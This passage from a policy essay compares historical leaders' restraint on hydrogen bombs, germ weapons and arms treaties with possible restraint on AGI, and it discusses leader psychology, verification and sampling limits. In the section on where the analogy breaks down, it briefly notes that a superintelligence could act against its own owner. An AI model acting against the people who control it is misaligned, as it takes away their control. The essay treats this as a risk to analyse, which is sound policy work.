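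The leaders who held back didn't necessarily understand the risks better than those who went ahead. Truman had read a clearer account of the hydrogen bomb's dangers than many leaders have read about AI, and Kennedy gave higher odds of disaster than Nixon or Thatcher did. How much the leaders stood to lose by holding back fits the decisions in the table better. The three decisions for restraint at the bottom all concerned something the leaders could replace or do without.

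Verification mattered when leaders valued a weapon and its value depended on what the rival did. Nixon gave up biological weapons without requiring inspections because the Soviet arsenal gave him no reason to want an American one. Reagan needed inspections for nuclear arms agreements, and often quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed mostly over inspection, with far more at stake.

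However, a weapon's value is partly a matter of opinion, and advisers can change a leader's mind about it. Lilienthal told Truman that the country's existing weapons already deterred an attack, and much the same argument persuaded Nixon to give up germ weapons 20 years later. Truman, who was not persuaded, heard it less than three months after the first Soviet atomic test, when Congress and the military were pressing for the Super. Few people in Washington cared much about germ weapons when Nixon heard it. Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody could use superintelligence safely as a weapon, and a president who became convinced of this might likewise give it up. A president would probably be easier to convince before a Chinese breakthrough than after one.

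Understanding the risk may have had a smaller effect on how leaders acted. Kennedy's fear of war made him look for a way to avoid it, and Reagan's gave him a reason to keep negotiating with a government he despised. Both leaders still needed a rival willing to make a deal.

### Whether it matters who the leader is

Political scientists have tested whether a country's pursuit of nuclear weapons depends on who leads it, and not only on rivalry and cost. In *When Leaders Matter*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz (2015) studied heads of government from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for differences in countries' wealth and security threats, they found that leaders who had taken part in an armed rebellion before coming to power, such as Mao Zedong in China, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think that people who have fought for their country's independence value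 it especially highly and trust other states less to protect it.

This is a correlation based on few cases, since only a couple of dozen countries have ever tried to get nuclear weapons. Countries that have had rebellions may also differ from others in ways not captured in the data. The study measures whether leaders had been rebels, not what they believed about catastrophe. It supports the view that leaders' backgrounds affect weapons decisions, but it can't show whether the same leader would decide differently after an adviser explained a risk.

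Jacques Hymans looked at beliefs more directly in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He analysed the speeches of leaders in France, India, Australia and Argentina to see how they thought of their own nation and its enemies. The ones who wanted the bomb combined fear of an enemy with great pride in their country's ability to stand up to it. Leaders who felt the fear without that pride tended to look for an ally's protection. Hymans also notes that most leaders whose countries could build nuclear weapons have not tried to. If he is right, a briefing about a dangerous Chinese AGI would push a proud president toward an American programme and a less confident one toward an agreement. But leaders choose their words for an audience, so speeches are an imperfect guide to what they believe.

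### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Nuclear weapons threatened their owner mainly through what an enemy or a careless officer might do, whereas a superintelligence could itself act against its owner. This gives a leader a stronger reason to hold back than Truman had. Physicists considered a similar danger before the first nuclear test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They could rule it out with equations they trusted, but nobody can yet do such a calculation for AGI.

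People also expect AGI to bring greater civilian benefits than the things that leaders gave up. Nobody expected germ weapons to cure cancer or make a country rich. The commission could tell Truman that the Super had no apparent peaceful use, but a president who stopped AGI would have to explain the loss of new medicines as well as military power. Narrow AI systems might partly replace AGI, as substitutes did for CFCs, but few people think they would provide all the benefits expected of AGI.

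Limits on AI would also be harder to verify. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could measure a missile and watch a crew destroy it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A model can be copied in minutes, so inspectors who saw one copy destroyed couldn't tell whether others remained. Rendall and colleagues also think that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. In 1949, the American government owned the whole nuclear weapons programme and could choose not to start on a new bomb, but private companies now build the most advanced AI, and they have investors who would fight a halt.

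Seven cases are also far too few to separate the effects of understanding, military value, substitutes and verification, especially when several of these changed together. The cases were picked because they involved famous, dramatic decisions. A list that included warnings about pandemics or climate change would have more leaders who accepted the science and spoke about it publicly but did little, and would probably show understanding having even less effect on what leaders do. The choice of countries also matters, because records from Washington are much easier to read than those from Moscow or Beijing.

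The record can also include only disasters that humanity survived. If the missile crisis had led to full nuclear war, there might be no historians to count it as a failure. Rendall and colleagues warn that decades without nuclear war have made governments act as though deterrence will work forever. A leader who reads these cases as proof that people always avert disaster in time would make the same mistake about AGI.
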